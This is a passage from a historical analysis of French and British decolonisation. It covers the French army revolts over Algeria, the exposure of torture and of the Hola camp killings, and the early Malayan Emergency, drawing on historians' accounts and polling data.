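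The doctrine of revolutionary war spread through official military journals. It held that the main objective was the population rather than territory, and that insurgents controlled the population through "parallel hierarchies", networks of political and social organisations that reached into every part of daily life. The army therefore had to build its own networks, until everyone was informing for it. Officers who followed the doctrine also saw colonial wars as fronts in a worldwide communist offensive, and some denied that Muslim nationalism existed. They counted the French Communist Party as part of the same enemy, although it was legal and often won a quarter of the vote.

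This doctrine required the army to do political work. In July 1955 the army set up psychological action bureaus to influence Algerians, and officers later ran local administration in much of the countryside. Grau also blames weak governments, which handed their powers to the generals with almost no guidance on how to use them.

To win Muslims over, officers promised that the army would never leave. In terms of the earlier model of loyalists' choices, they were trying to convince people that p, the chance of withdrawal, was zero. If the government withdrew, the officers would have broken their word to people who had risked their lives on it. Major Hélie Denoix de Saint Marc, whose regiment seized Algiers in 1961, told his judges that he could not abandon the Muslims who had fought beside him. Challe made a similar appeal in his proclamation during the putsch and warned that Algiers might become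 a Soviet base.

The killing of harkis in 1962 showed that the fear for loyalists was justified. But Grau relies heavily on officers who published their views or went on trial for them, and most officers did neither. Rynja, in a Dutch thesis on the 1961 putsch, finds that Challe had barely any support in the army.

### May 1958: the threat to land in Paris

France had no proper government for weeks in the spring of 1958. Pierre Pflimlin, the candidate for prime minister, had mentioned possible negotiations with the FLN. On 13 May, as the National Assembly prepared to vote on him, settlers in Algiers led by the student Pierre Lagaillarde stormed the main government building. Paratroopers did little to stop them. General Massu, who had commanded in the Battle of Algiers, became head of a Committee of Public Safety formed by soldiers and rioters. The Assembly confirmed Pflimlin that night by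 274 votes to 129.

In January 1957, extremists who thought General Raoul Salan, the commander in Algeria, would abandon the territory tried to kill him, but killed his aide, Major Rodier, instead. Tribune socialiste (1961) argued that the attack showed Salan how powerful these groups were and how many accomplices they had. On 15 May 1958 Salan called for de Gaulle, and some of the people who had wanted Salan dead cheered him. De Gaulle announced the same day that he was ready to take power. Some of de Gaulle's followers had been plotting against the Fourth Republic for years, and Abramovici (2011) argues in *Le putsch des généraux* that they used the army's frustrations to regain power.

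On 24 May paratroopers took control of Corsica without bloodshed. Officers meanwhile prepared Operation Resurrection, in which paratroopers from Algeria and south-west France would land near Paris and join sympathetic units there. Pflimlin could not count on the army or the police to resist them. He resigned on 28 May, and President René Coty threatened to resign too unless parliament accepted de Gaulle. Parliament accepted him on 1 June, by 329 votes to 224, and the plotters called off the landing. Historians still disagree about how far de Gaulle encouraged the plan, but he clearly benefited from it.

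The public had not been demanding de Gaulle's return. In January 1958 only 13 per cent wanted him as prime minister, according to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, although that was more than for any other politician on the pollsters' list. In August, 55 per cent told Ifop that the army's role since 13 May had been useful to France, and only 17 per cent called it harmful. Officers could easily have concluded that they had a right to a say in Algerian policy.

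### January 1960: Barricades Week

Massu criticised de Gaulle's Algerian policy in an interview with a German newspaper in January 1960, and de Gaulle removed him from Algiers. On 24 January settlers led by Lagaillarde and Joseph Ortiz, a café owner, built barricades in the city centre. Many belonged to the Territorial Units, a part-time settler militia, and brought their army weapons.

Mobile gendarmes, a military police force, advanced to clear the streets that evening and came under fire. A historical note from the Gendarmerie nationale describes 37 minutes of crossfire from blocks of flats, a customs barracks and the roof terrace of the main post office, and counts only 69 bullets fired by the gendarmes. Fourteen gendarmes and six to eight demonstrators died. The gendarmerie has an interest in denying that its men shot first, but the historian Jacques Frémeaux also thinks they probably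 did not.

The paratroopers who should have advanced with the gendarmes arrived late. For days afterwards they surrounded the barricades without attacking them, but no regiment joined the revolt. On 29 January de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform, upheld self-determination and told the army to restore order. Commanders then tightened the cordon, and the insurgents gave up on 1 February.

The government disbanded the Territorial Units and the psychological action bureaus and transferred several colonels who had sympathised with the settlers. De Gaulle's approval rating rose from 67 per cent at his election in December 1958 to 75 per cent during the crisis. But the army had shown that it would not readily shoot at settlers, so anyone planning another revolt could hope that it would not shoot at fellow soldiers either.

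### April 1961: the generals' putsch

Four retired generals, Challe, Salan, André Zeller and Edmond Jouhaud, led the next attempt. Challe had been the least involved in earlier plots, and his offensive against the ALN had made him the most respected of the four among serving officers.

On the night of 21–22 April 1961, the Foreign Legion's First Foreign Parachute Regiment took Algiers. It arrested the commander-in-chief and the government's chief representative and seized the radio station. Few people in the city had expected it, according to a Swiss diplomat's report published by Dodis, the Swiss diplomatic documents service. A few days earlier, a police chief had assured the diplomat that few settlers were planting bombs in Algiers and that he would soon have the men and money to deal with them. The rebels put the police chief out of action and freed the jailed bombers while thousands cheered.

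Several other parachute and Legion regiments joined, but most of the army did not. General de Pouilly, the commander in Oran, refused and withdrew from the city. General Gouraud in Constantine hesitated, joined, and then changed his mind. *Alger ne répond plus !* (Mouillé 2023), a memoir by a gendarmerie captain on the staff in Constantine, describes Legionnaires and paratroopers in revolt, other officers divided and the ordinary troops hostile. The navy stayed loyal. In Paris, police arrested General Jacques Faure, who was meant to lead the rising there, within hours of the seizure of Algiers.

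At 8 p.m. on Sunday 23 April, de Gaulle spoke on radio and television, again in uniform. He mocked the leaders as a "quartet" of retired generals, assumed emergency powers under Article 16 of the constitution, and forbade all French people, above all soldiers, to obey them. Later that night the prime minister, Michel Debré, warned that paratroopers might land near Paris. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, which collects case studies of civil resistance, he closed the airports and asked people to hurry to the airfields if they heard sirens and talk the arriving soldiers out of rebelling. Hundreds went and prepared vehicles to block the runways. On Monday ten million workers joined a one-hour strike.

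The rebels controlled Radio Algiers but could not stop conscripts from hearing de Gaulle. According to Brazzoduro's *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, portable transistor radios went on sale in France in 1956 and had sold in huge numbers by 1960. They were light and ran for up to six months on ordinary batteries. Conscripts often pooled their money to buy one, and the army's own newspaper advertised them. Most conscripts preferred commercial stations that broadcast from outside France, such as Radio Monte-Carlo, which repeated de Gaulle's speech every hour. The generals tried to win the conscripts over by promising them a shorter term of service.

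According to the database, most loyal conscripts in Algeria then stayed in their barracks. Some soldiers deliberately lost orders or slowed down transport and communications, and some units elected committees to replace their officers. In a few regiments the men locked up their officers, as *L’insoumission pendant la guerre d’Algérie* also reports. Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter aircraft out of Algeria, which left the rebels with little means of reaching Paris, and other pilots faked engine failure. Civil servants stayed at home or hid files.

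France also had a nuclear test site at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara. According to a chronology on the Marxists Internet Archive, technicians hastily exploded a device there on 25 April so that the rebels could not capture it. The test did take place that day, but the motive is harder to establish.

By then the Algiers police had returned to the government's side. De Gaulle ordered loyal troops to fire on the rebels, but none did, and the loyal troops often pulled back to avoid a clash. Challe gave up the revolt that night, and the First Foreign Parachute Regiment returned to its base at Zéralda, 30 kilometres away. Challe surrendered, and Zeller soon did too, while Salan and Jouhaud went into hiding. The rebels had killed at least three people. De Gaulle's approval rating was 72 per cent.

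### Whether conscripts defeated the putsch

Louis Terrenoire, the information minister, called the outcome a "victory of the transistors". Mitsuishi largely agrees in *De Gaulle's 'victoire du transistor' of 1961 against Generals' Putsch*, crediting the broadcast and the passive resistance that followed. The Global Nonviolent Action Database reaches a similar conclusion but also gives some credit to civilians and civil servants. Brazzoduro considers the minister's phrase excessive.

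The order of events supports Brazzoduro. The rising in Paris had collapsed on 22 April, and de Pouilly had refused to join, before conscripts heard de Gaulle's speech on the evening of the 23rd. The rebels had therefore lost their best chance of taking power in France before he spoke. La Presse anarchiste (2013) reproduces an editorial from the time which argued that a simultaneous attack on Paris would certainly have succeeded if the government had not known about the plans. "Certainly" is too strong, since the plotters would still have had to hold the capital against strikes and loyal units. But the editorial, though no tribute to de Gaulle, considered his speech decisive for the conscripts because it made their opposition to the rebels legal.

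The speech probably changed officers' calculations too. Many commanders were waiting to see who would win, and few wanted to fight other French soldiers. An officer who joined Challe after 23 April had to expect his own men to disobey him. He also knew that neighbouring commanders faced the same problem and were therefore less likely to join. Conscripts did much of the army's driving, signalling and supply work, so they could immobilise a regiment by refusing to work.

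Conscripts could hardly have stopped the putsch if the regular officers had been united. In Tribune socialiste (1961), the paper's own party, which opposed the war, saluted the many conscripts who had disobeyed the putsch leaders, but also thanked the regular officers and NCOs who had done the same. Pilots, who were also mostly professionals, deprived the rebels of the aircraft they needed. *Comment de Gaulle fit échouer le putsch d'Alger* (Vaïsse, 2011), a history based on declassified archives, gives de Gaulle the main credit for the putsch's failure.

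The putsch most likely stayed confined to Algeria because officers were divided and the plot failed in Paris, and it then collapsed within two days because conscripts refused orders. Had they obeyed, Challe might have held Algiers for weeks and forced de Gaulle to bargain. Quemeneur counted draft evaders, but nobody seems to have counted the units that refused orders, so exactly how much the conscripts contributed to the collapse remains uncertain.

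### Why 1958 succeeded and 1961 failed

Soldiers faced a much simpler choice in 1958 than in 1961. Salan was the lawful commander in 1958, and the government in Paris confirmed his powers even after the riot, hoping to keep him loyal. Conscripts could obey their officers without having to decide whether they were rebelling. In 1961 the revolt's leaders were retired officers, and the president personally forbade soldiers to obey them.

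The rebels of 1958 also had a candidate to lead the government, de Gaulle, whom parliament could legally accept. He had not said clearly what he would do in Algeria, so settlers, officers and many people who wanted peace could all place their hopes in him. The Fourth Republic ended because most of its deputies preferred him to a possible civil war, and voters approved a new constitution that September. Challe had no such candidate, and he wanted to continue the war three months after voters had backed de Gaulle's bill on self-determination.

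The putsch's failure removed much of the remaining resistance to withdrawal inside the army. The government disbanded the First Foreign Parachute Regiment and two other parachute regiments and dismissed or transferred hundreds of officers. Negotiations opened at Évian on 20 May, less than four weeks after Challe gave up. Both sides had originally planned the talks for early April, so the putsch did not cause them. But after it failed, generals could no longer plausibly threaten to block an agreement. The revolt had also shown that holding Algeria meant keeping most of the army there under officers whom France could not fully trust. That risk did not appear in any military budget, but it belongs in g, the model's holding cost, and winning the war would not have removed it.

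The effect on the timing was probably modest, since agreement still took another ten months.

### The OAS campaign

The OAS, or Secret Army Organisation, began among exiles in Madrid in early 1961. Salan became its leader after the putsch, and deserters joined settlers in its cells. Its best-known killers, the Delta commandos, served under Lieutenant Roger Degueldre, who had deserted from the First Foreign Parachute Regiment. They bombed buildings and murdered Muslims, officials and liberal Europeans. The OAS hoped to provoke the FLN into reprisals, wreck the negotiations and force the army to side with the settlers. Estimates of the number it killed are usually around 2,000 or higher. Grau observes that these officers had taken up the terrorist methods they had condemned in the FLN.

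The OAS campaign frightened people in France but did not win them over. In December 1961, 67 per cent told Ifop that they did not want the OAS to block an agreement with the FLN, while 5 per cent said they did. The army's reputation had also suffered. In August 1961, only 31 per cent thought officers would stay loyal in another coup attempt, and 32 per cent thought they would not. For the police, the figures were 51 per cent and 16 per cent.

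No regiment defected to the OAS. On 23 March 1962, days after the ceasefire, its gunmen killed several conscripts in Bab el-Oued, a working-class settler district of Algiers. The army sealed off the district and attacked with armoured vehicles and aircraft. Three days later, soldiers fired on a crowd of settlers marching in protest and killed dozens. The army had avoided such a confrontation in 1960, but now the OAS was killing soldiers and the government had already signed an agreement. The share of French people who trusted the army to enforce the agreement rose from 55 per cent on 20 March to 74 per cent a week later. De Gaulle's approval rating that month was 70 per cent.

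Police captured Jouhaud in March and Salan in April. In June, settler activists agreed a truce with Algerian members of the transitional executive in Algiers. By then, the OAS had helped drive out the settlers it claimed to defend.

### Trials and amnesties

De Gaulle used his emergency powers to create a High Military Tribunal that allowed no appeals. Tribune socialiste (1961) objected that the tribunal's president also belonged to the constitutional body that had approved both the emergency powers and the tribunal, and warned that the accused would pose as martyrs. The tribunal gave Challe and Zeller 15 years each and sentenced Salan and Jouhaud to death in their absence.

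After the capture of Jouhaud and Salan, the military tribunal again sentenced Jouhaud to death but gave Salan, his superior, life imprisonment. De Gaulle angrily abolished the tribunal and later commuted Jouhaud's sentence. France executed four men for OAS crimes, including Degueldre and Jean Bastien-Thiry, an air force officer who had organised an ambush of de Gaulle's car in August 1962. Challe left prison in 1966 and Salan in 1968, the year of a general amnesty. In 1982 a Socialist government restored the surviving rebel generals to the army's reserve list.

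## Exposure of torture and detention-camp killings

On 22 March 1962, four days after signing the Évian agreements, the French government granted amnesty to soldiers for offences committed in operations against the Algerian revolt. The amnesty covered torture, which French newspapers had been reporting since January 1955. If Merom is right about educated citizens' objections to brutality, these reports should have helped end the war.

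Exposing abuse can only end colonial rule through a chain of events. Someone who saw or survived the abuse has to talk, and someone else has to publish the account. The government usually denies it, so an inquiry has to contradict the denial. Parliament then has to make the abuse politically damaging for ministers, who have to decide that changing the policy would do them less harm than defending it. Even then, they may improve how the camps are run rather than withdraw from the colony.

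### Torture in Algeria

The government had good evidence of torture within months of the first FLN attacks. In March 1955 Roger Wuillaume, a senior inspector, reported that the police in Algeria commonly beat suspects and used water and electricity on them. He recommended allowing some of these methods under supervision.

Much more evidence of torture became public in 1957, during the Battle of Algiers. In February the Catholic weekly Témoignage chrétien printed the letters of Jean Muller, a recalled soldier who had died in Algeria, and other recalled soldiers soon published their own accounts. General Jacques de Bollardière, a decorated Free French officer who commanded a sector near Algiers, objected to Massu's methods and asked to leave his post. L'Express published a letter from him on 29 March, and the army punished him by confining him in a fortress for 60 days. No other general serving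 in Algeria publicly condemned torture.

Guy Mollet's government appointed a commission to safeguard individual rights, which could investigate but not prosecute. In September, the commission confirmed that abuses had occurred. The government did not publish the commission's report, but Le Monde printed it in December.

The two best-known cases are those of Maurice Audin and Henri Alleg. On 11 June 1957 paratroopers arrested Audin, a 25-year-old mathematician at the University of Algiers and a member of the banned Algerian Communist Party. The next day they arrested Alleg, the former editor of a banned newspaper, when he came to Audin's flat. They tortured both men. Alleg survived, but Audin's family never saw him again. The army told his wife, Josette, that he had escaped during a transfer.

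Academics in Paris took up Audin's case. In December 1957 the Sorbonne examined his doctoral thesis in his absence and awarded him the degree. In *L'Affaire Audin*, published in May 1958, the historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet compared the soldiers' statements and concluded that the soldiers had invented the escape. Josette Audin had filed a complaint for murder, but the courts closed the case in 1962.

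Alleg described his torture in a manuscript that his lawyers smuggled out of prison a few pages at a time. Éditions de Minuit published it as *La Question* in February 1958. It sold roughly 60,000 copies before the police seized the remaining stock in late March, and a Swiss edition soon replaced it. The authorities also seized newspapers that discussed the book. The seizures cost publishers money and must have made editors more cautious, but people who wanted the facts could still find them.

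In April four well-known writers, including Jean-Paul Sartre and André Malraux, called on the president to condemn torture. By June Malraux was a minister under de Gaulle and was telling reporters that torture must stop, but it continued.

The Manifesto of the 121, signed by 121 writers, academics and artists in September 1960, went beyond exposing abuses and declared that Frenchmen were justified in refusing to fight the Algerian people, and that others were justified in helping Algerians. The signatories timed it to coincide with the trial of a French network that had carried money for the FLN. Sartre's journal, Les Temps modernes, appeared with blank pages where the text should have been. The government barred the signatories from state radio and television, prosecuted some of them, and suspended some who worked for the state.

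The manifesto came too late to explain de Gaulle's offer of self-determination, which he had made a year earlier.

In France, the exposure of torture did not lead parliament to restrain the army. In July 1957, less than four months after Bollardière's letter appeared, the National Assembly renewed the special powers for Algeria and extended some of them to mainland France. No minister lost office over torture. The soldiers and settlers who brought down the Fourth Republic in May 1958 were not protesting against the army's brutality.

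### The killings at Hola

Britain's most damaging scandal came more than two years after the army had finished fighting Mau Mau. By 1959 the Kenya government had released about 77,000 of its 78,000 detainees. It required detainees to confess to taking the Mau Mau oath and to work their way through the camps towards release. Dingle Foot, a Labour MP who had visited several camps, pointed out that a man who had never taken the oath could leave only by making a false confession.

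About 85 of the remaining detainees were in the closed section of Hola, a camp near the Tana River, where they refused to work. Hansard's *Hola Detention Camp*, the official record of the House of Commons debate of 16 June 1959, describes in detail what happened to them. In February a senior prison officer named Cowan drew up a plan to make them work on an irrigation scheme. Any who refused would be "manhandled to the site of work and forced to carry out the task". Cowan later said he meant that warders would move the men's arms for them.

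Cowan wanted the men taken out in four groups and given work that needed no tools. But the camp commandant, Sullivan, had heard the plan only in outline. He asked for a written copy and for a senior officer to help him, and received neither. On 3 March he marched all the men out together, with warders who carried batons and were allowed to use them if there was trouble. The warders beat ten men to death, and an eleventh died later. Only four of the eleven had ever stood trial. Another 22 men went to the camp hospital, so more than a third of the group were dead or injured.

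On 4 March, after a meeting of ministers in Nairobi, the Kenya government announced that the deaths had occurred "after they had drunk water from a water cart". Campbell, the deputy commissioner of prisons, had visited Hola that day and described the beatings in his report as "scuffles". He later tried to defend the announcement by pointing out that it used the word "after", not "because". Goudie, the magistrate who held the inquest, dismissed this as playing with words, but could not establish whether anyone had intended to mislead the public.

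Medical evidence at the inquest showed that violence had caused all the deaths, contradicting the claim that water was to blame. The European in charge of the irrigation scheme testified that he had seen warders continuously beating men who were causing no disturbance. Goudie found that some of the beating was lawful because it stopped escapes or attacks on the warders, but that more of it was illegal because the warders were forcing men to work or punishing them for refusing.

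The inquest depended on witnesses from outside the closed camp because the detainees had good reason to keep quiet. One detainee, Kariuki, told the court he was afraid of what would happen when he returned to Hola. According to Hansard (1959), the government would not promise to transfer him, and he declined to testify without a lawyer. A district officer also told the inquest that the general attitude among the Europeans was "not to say anything".

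The finding that some force had been lawful made prosecution harder. On 14 May, the colonial under-secretary, Julian Amery, told the Commons that Kenya's attorney-general would bring no charges (Hansard, 1959). The prosecution would have had to prove both which warder struck a blow and that the blow was illegal. The Labour MP Sydney Silverman asked whether the attorney-general had considered a collective charge of conspiracy to murder. Amery replied that the legal position was more difficult than that.

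The scandal had reached readers abroad before the full Commons debate, including through TIME's *Kenya* (1959), published on 8 June. Frank Soskice, opening for Labour on 16 June, argued that the plan had been illegal from the start and asked for a public inquiry into who had approved it. The colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, called the deaths a terrible thing to have happened under British rule. But he refused the inquiry and defended the camps, saying that simply locking the men up would have left tens of thousands of committed Mau Mau members whom Kenya could never safely release. The government won the vote by 314 to 255. A few days before the debate, according to Hansard (1959), Lennox-Boyd had told the House that detention without trial would continue for as long as the situation in Kenya strictly required it.

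### Powell's argument

The Commons debated Hola again on the night of 27 July, after the government had published the inquest record and the results of disciplinary proceedings. Sullivan had to leave the service but kept his gratuity. The commissioner of prisons, Lewis, received a reprimand and would retire slightly early.

Enoch Powell, a Conservative MP who had voted with the government in June, spoke at 1.15 in the morning. He relied mainly on a note that Lewis had sent to Kenya's defence minister on 17 February. In it, Lewis warned that under Cowan's plan someone might get "hurt or even killed", and recommended asking the colony's Security Council for a decision. He attached Sullivan's request for help, which showed that Sullivan had misunderstood the plan. The ministers for defence and African affairs approved the operation without consulting the council and left the prison service to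 carry it out. Powell concluded that the ministers were responsible, as well as Sullivan and Lewis.

Powell answered three excuses. Some MPs had described the dead men as subhuman, but he replied that nobody who believed in rehabilitating such men could treat their deaths as mattering less. Others worried about morale in the colonial service, but he thought punishing subordinates while sparing the people who gave the orders would hurt it more. To those who said Africa was different, he answered that Britain could not have "African standards in Africa" and British ones at home.

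Powell's subject in this speech was how Britain should govern while it remained, and he did not call for withdrawal from Kenya. He said that Lennox-Boyd was completely blameless and praised his record as colonial secretary. He assumed that Britain would leave representative institutions behind wherever it gave up its rule, and he thought that avoiding responsibility was a poor way to establish them. Historians have still read a great deal into the speech. Nissimi (2006), in *Mau Mau and the Decolonisation of Kenya*, summarises David Anderson's view that if a rising figure on the right believed Britain had no right to stay without moral leadership, the empire was finished.

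The House of Lords debated Hola two days later. Lord Pakenham, the opposition peer who opened the debate, argued that the governor of Kenya should have resigned, or Lennox-Boyd if the governor would not. The government's spokesman called this an emotional reaction and pointed to the number of detainees the government had already released (Hansard, 1959). Exposure had gone much further than in France, since an official inquiry had publicly contradicted the government's account within months. But no one was prosecuted, no minister resigned, and there was no public inquiry into ministers' conduct.

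### Cyprus and Batang Kali

The Greek government exposed British practices in Cyprus by bringing a case under the European Convention on Human Rights. It could do so because Britain had extended the Convention to the island. Greece's first application, in May 1956, challenged emergency measures that included whipping and collective punishment. Its second, in July 1957, listed 49 alleged cases of torture or ill-treatment. Investigators from the European Commission of Human Rights visited Cyprus in 1958. By then Britain had repealed the rules on whipping and collective punishment, and the commission broadly accepted Britain's justification for using emergency powers.

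The investigation of the torture claims stopped because Britain, Greece and Turkey had agreed on the future of Cyprus in February 1959. Greece no longer wanted to pursue the matter, and the Council of Europe closed both cases that year. The applications embarrassed Britain and probably helped to end some punishments. But the settlement came before any judgment on torture, so such a judgment could not have forced Britain to settle.

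On 12 December 1948 a patrol of Scots Guards shot dead 24 unarmed men at a rubber estate at Batang Kali in Malaya. The army claimed that the men had been trying to escape, and the colony's attorney-general accepted the soldiers' account. In 1970, more than twelve years after Malaya's independence, The People newspaper published statements by former guardsmen who described a massacre. The Labour government ordered a police investigation, but the authorities ended it after the Conservatives won the election that June, before detectives had travelled to Malaysia.

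Toye, in *Rhetoric and Imperial Decline*, asks why Hola became a scandal when Batang Kali had not. Part of the reason must be that the government could not describe the dead at Hola as casualties of a military operation. They were prisoners, and a magistrate heard evidence about their deaths in court. The Malayan killings happened in the first year of an emergency, while Hola happened when the Kenya government was claiming that the danger had largely passed. Labour was in power in 1948, but by the time of Hola it was a determined opposition that was already asking about the Kenyan camps and had called for an inquiry a week before the deaths.

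### Whether exposure caused withdrawal

The dates alone rule out a simple connection between public knowledge and withdrawal.

| Case | When the abuse became widely known in the metropole | Official result at the time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batang Kali, 1948 | 1970 | Colony's attorney-general accepted the soldiers' account | August 1957 |
| Torture in Algeria | 1957–58 | Commission without power to prosecute; seizures; amnesty in 1962 | July 1962 |
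| Ill-treatment in Cyprus | 1956–57 | Some punishments repealed; Council of Europe closed both cases in 1959 | August 1960 |
| Hola, March 1959 | Spring and summer 1959 | Inquest found illegal force; two early retirements; no prosecutions | December 1963 |

Britain left Malaya without any public scandal over Batang Kali, so exposure was not necessary for withdrawal. It was also not enough to end a war quickly. France fought on for four years after Alleg's book appeared, and the Challe offensive, its most successful military campaign, came after the torture was public knowledge.

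Exposure may still have turned some French people against the war. Support for talks rose during 1957, as the soldiers' accounts appeared, but a majority already favoured talks a month before Alleg's book came out, and the war's other burdens could also explain the rise. Intellectuals and students cared about torture, and many of them had an audience. They are the sort of public Merom has in mind. But de Gaulle's known reasons for leaving were mostly about money, population and France's position abroad. Torture was relevant to the last of these because it gave the FLN material for its campaign at the United Nations.

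The Conservatives increased their majority in the October 1959 election, and Toye finds no evidence that the Hola killings seriously hurt them. According to Toye, 32 per cent of Labour candidates and 20 per cent of Liberals mentioned the killings in their election addresses, but no Conservatives did. Labour's James Callaghan attacked the government over Hola in a television broadcast. Lennox-Boyd replied the next evening by blaming African warders who he said had lost their heads, although a British officer had given the orders and the colony's ministers had approved the plan. Voters may have disapproved of the killings but cared more about other issues.

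The effect on individual ministers is easier to document. Iain Macleod, who succeeded Lennox-Boyd after the election, soon moved Kenya towards majority rule. In *Blundell's Kenya*, a review of the settler leader Michael Blundell's memoirs, Macleod (1964) confirmed that Hola had helped convince him that Kenya needed swift change. A man who had helped cover up other beatings recalled in Nation's *Horrors of Hola detention camp* that he gave Macleod the files and that Macleod was very shocked.

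Hola was only one of the things that persuaded Macleod. In the same review he called the earlier decision to move the Gold Coast, now Ghana, towards independence the true watershed for Africa. Bogdanor (2012), in *Iain Macleod and Decolonisation*, quotes him describing the Devlin report of July 1959 as decisive. That report, from an official inquiry into the emergency in Nyasaland, now Malawi, concluded that the territory was temporarily "a police state". But Bogdanor also reports that in the spring of 1959 Macleod wrote to Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, warning that unreasonable delay in transferring power would endanger white minorities. Hola could have prompted this letter, which predates the Devlin report, though Macleod's argument in it concerned the settlers' future rather than the treatment of detainees.

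Nissimi doubts that British liberal opinion drove the decision to leave Kenya, because it had not stopped the much more violent campaign of the early 1950s. The public knew something about that campaign and stayed largely silent. She thinks ministers became more worried about a second Mau Mau rebellion after defeating the first, even though no comparable revolt was under way. In December 1961 Macmillan wrote in his diary that holding on would mean "a long and cruel campaign – Mau Mau and all that".

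Exposure and fear of another revolt were probably connected. Suppressing a new rebellion would have required more camps, and after Hola ministers had to expect that deaths in them might become public. In the model, this expectation raised g, the holding cost, even though the army had already won and voters had just re-elected the government. It would also explain how eleven deaths could affect policy more than the thousands before them. The evidence is thin because ministers rarely wrote down that they were giving up territory to avoid embarrassment. In July 1959 the Cabinet was still more concerned with presentation. According to Nissimi, it thought it convenient to publish the Hola papers together with the Devlin report, hoping that memories of Mau Mau would soften the criticism over Nyasaland.

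### Later acknowledgements

Both governments acknowledged some of these abuses decades later, too late to affect who ruled the territories. In 2001 General Paul Aussaresses, who had run a unit of killers and interrogators in Algiers, admitted in a memoir that he had tortured and executed prisoners. The amnesties protected him from prosecution for these acts, so a French court fined him for justifying war crimes in print.

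President François Hollande acknowledged in 2014 that Audin had not escaped but had died in detention. In September 2018 Emmanuel Macron said that soldiers had either tortured Audin to death or executed him after torturing him. He also held the French state responsible for the system of arrest and detention that had made this possible, and asked Josette Audin for forgiveness. Macron acknowledged in 2021 that French soldiers had murdered the nationalist lawyer Ali Boumendjel, and in 2024 that they had murdered the FLN leader Larbi Ben M'hidi. The authorities had passed off both deaths as suicides.

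Macron ruled out a general apology for colonial rule. In December 2025 Algeria's lower house of parliament voted for a bill declaring French colonisation a state crime and demanding an apology.

Britain acted under pressure from lawsuits. During a case brought by elderly Kenyans, the Foreign Office admitted in 2011 that it still held thousands of files that officials had removed from former colonies. The following year the High Court ruled that the case could go to trial despite the long delay. On 6 June 2013 the foreign secretary, William Hague, told the Commons that the government recognised and sincerely regretted that Kenyans had suffered torture. He announced a settlement of £19.9 million, including legal costs, for 5,228 claimants, or less than £4,000 each. The government continued to deny legal liability.

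Wambugu Nyingi, one of the original claimants, had survived Hola. Rebisz (2019), in *Hola Another British Scandal*, describes the claim as successful, although it ended in a settlement rather than a judgment. A second action by about 40,000 Kenyans failed in 2018, largely because too much time had passed. In January 2019 Britain agreed to pay £1 million to 33 Cypriots who said its forces had tortured them, again without admitting liability. In Nairobi in 2023, King Charles III spoke of "abhorrent and unjustifiable acts of violence" during the emergency but did not apologise.

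The families of the men killed at Batang Kali have had neither a settlement nor an inquiry. The UK Supreme Court rejected their demand for an inquiry in 2015, and the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear their case in 2018.

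## Malaya: independence used as part of the campaign

Britain ended its rule in Malaya in August 1957 without a military defeat, an army revolt, a public scandal or much protest over conscription. About 2,100 guerrillas were still in the jungle, and the emergency lasted almost three more years. British troops stayed to fight the guerrillas on behalf of an elected Malayan government that was as hostile to communism as Britain was. Independence undercut the insurgents' claim to be fighting for it, and Britain gave up little that it wanted to keep.

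### The party and the squatters

The Malayan Communist Party (MCP) had led guerrillas against the Japanese occupation of 1941–45, which made its fighters heroes to many Chinese. After the war it worked mainly through trade unions and alliances with other parties. According to Hack's *The Emergency 1948–1960*, its leaders decided at meetings in March and May 1948 to return to violence by killing selected opponents, such as strike-breakers, and to prepare for a full revolt later. Britain declared a national emergency on 18 June, before the party was ready. The party had also just discovered that its leader, Lai Teck, had worked for French, British and Japanese intelligence. His successor, Chin Peng, was 23, according to Stubbs's *Debating the Malayan Emergency*.

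The party's army, the Malayan National Liberation Army, depended heavily on squatters, rural Chinese who lived near the edge of the jungle without legal title to their land. A civilian network called the Min Yuen collected food, money and information from them. Some squatters helped willingly, and others helped because the guerrillas threatened them. Hack estimates that there were up to a million sympathisers, whereas Hazelton, in *The "Hearts and Minds" Fallacy*, describes a small, marginal base that the guerrillas held together largely by coercion.

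More than 90 per cent of the insurgents and their supporters were Chinese, in a country that was about 49 per cent Malay, 38 per cent Chinese and 12 per cent Indian. Violence between Malays and Chinese in 1945 and 1946 had killed several hundred people, and many Malays feared Chinese domination. The party founded a Malay regiment in Pahang in 1949, but the British concentrated troops against it and many of its men had surrendered by the end of the year.

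Britain had strong reasons to fight. As late as 1950, Malayan tin and rubber earned up to a third of the dollar income of the Sterling Area, the group of countries that kept their trade balances at the Bank of England. Britain also planned to make Singapore its main naval and military base east of Suez.

### Mass coercion, 1948–50

At first the police and army knew very little about who the guerrillas were, so they pressured whole communities near the jungle. They burned huts and shot people who ran away, and the killings at Batang Kali took place during these months. In January 1949 commanders told troops to shout before shooting.

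The government then relied more on identity papers. It had registered most of the population by early 1949, so police could check who belonged in a district. The guerrillas saw the danger and confiscated people's identity cards. During 1949, the authorities used Emergency Regulation 17D to detain the inhabitants of 16 rural areas. They also began deporting large numbers of people, mostly to China.

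None of this ended the revolt. In Pahang during 1949, the guerrillas attacked in groups of 100 to 200, and in February 1950 they overran the police post at Bukit Kepong in Johor. According to Stubbs, historians generally agree that the government was losing the initiative by then.

### The Briggs Plan, 1950–52

Lieutenant-General Sir Harold Briggs arrived in the spring of 1950 as Director of Operations, a new post. His plan of 24 May set up joint decision-making for the campaign and called for resettling the squatters. Work began in Johor on 1 June and was meant to move steadily north, clearing the country of guerrillas.

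Soldiers usually arrived at dawn, gathered the inhabitants, burned their houses and took them to a guarded settlement. From 1952 the government called these settlements New Villages. Guards searched people at the gates for food and other supplies. In some areas shops could sell rice only if it was cooked, because cooked rice spoiled too quickly in the heat to be of much use for guerrilla stockpiles.

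The table shows the scale of these measures, using figures from Hack, Stubbs, Hazelton, and her Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*.

| Measure | Number of people | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Resettlement in New Villages | About 573,000, in 480 villages | Late 1949 to 1954, mostly 1950–52 |
| Regrouping of plantation and mine workers in defended housing | Roughly as many again | Under way by 1951 |
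| Deportation | 31,249, over nine tenths of them Chinese | 1948–55, mostly before the end of 1952 |
| Detention without trial for more than 28 days | 34,000 | During the emergency |

Planners had expected the resettlement campaign to move fewer than 300,000 people. By the end of 1951 it had moved 385,000 by one scholar's count and just over 400,000 by an official one. The Korean War began in the same month as the campaign and helped to pay for it. The war quadrupled the price of rubber, doubled the price of tin and roughly doubled the government's revenue.

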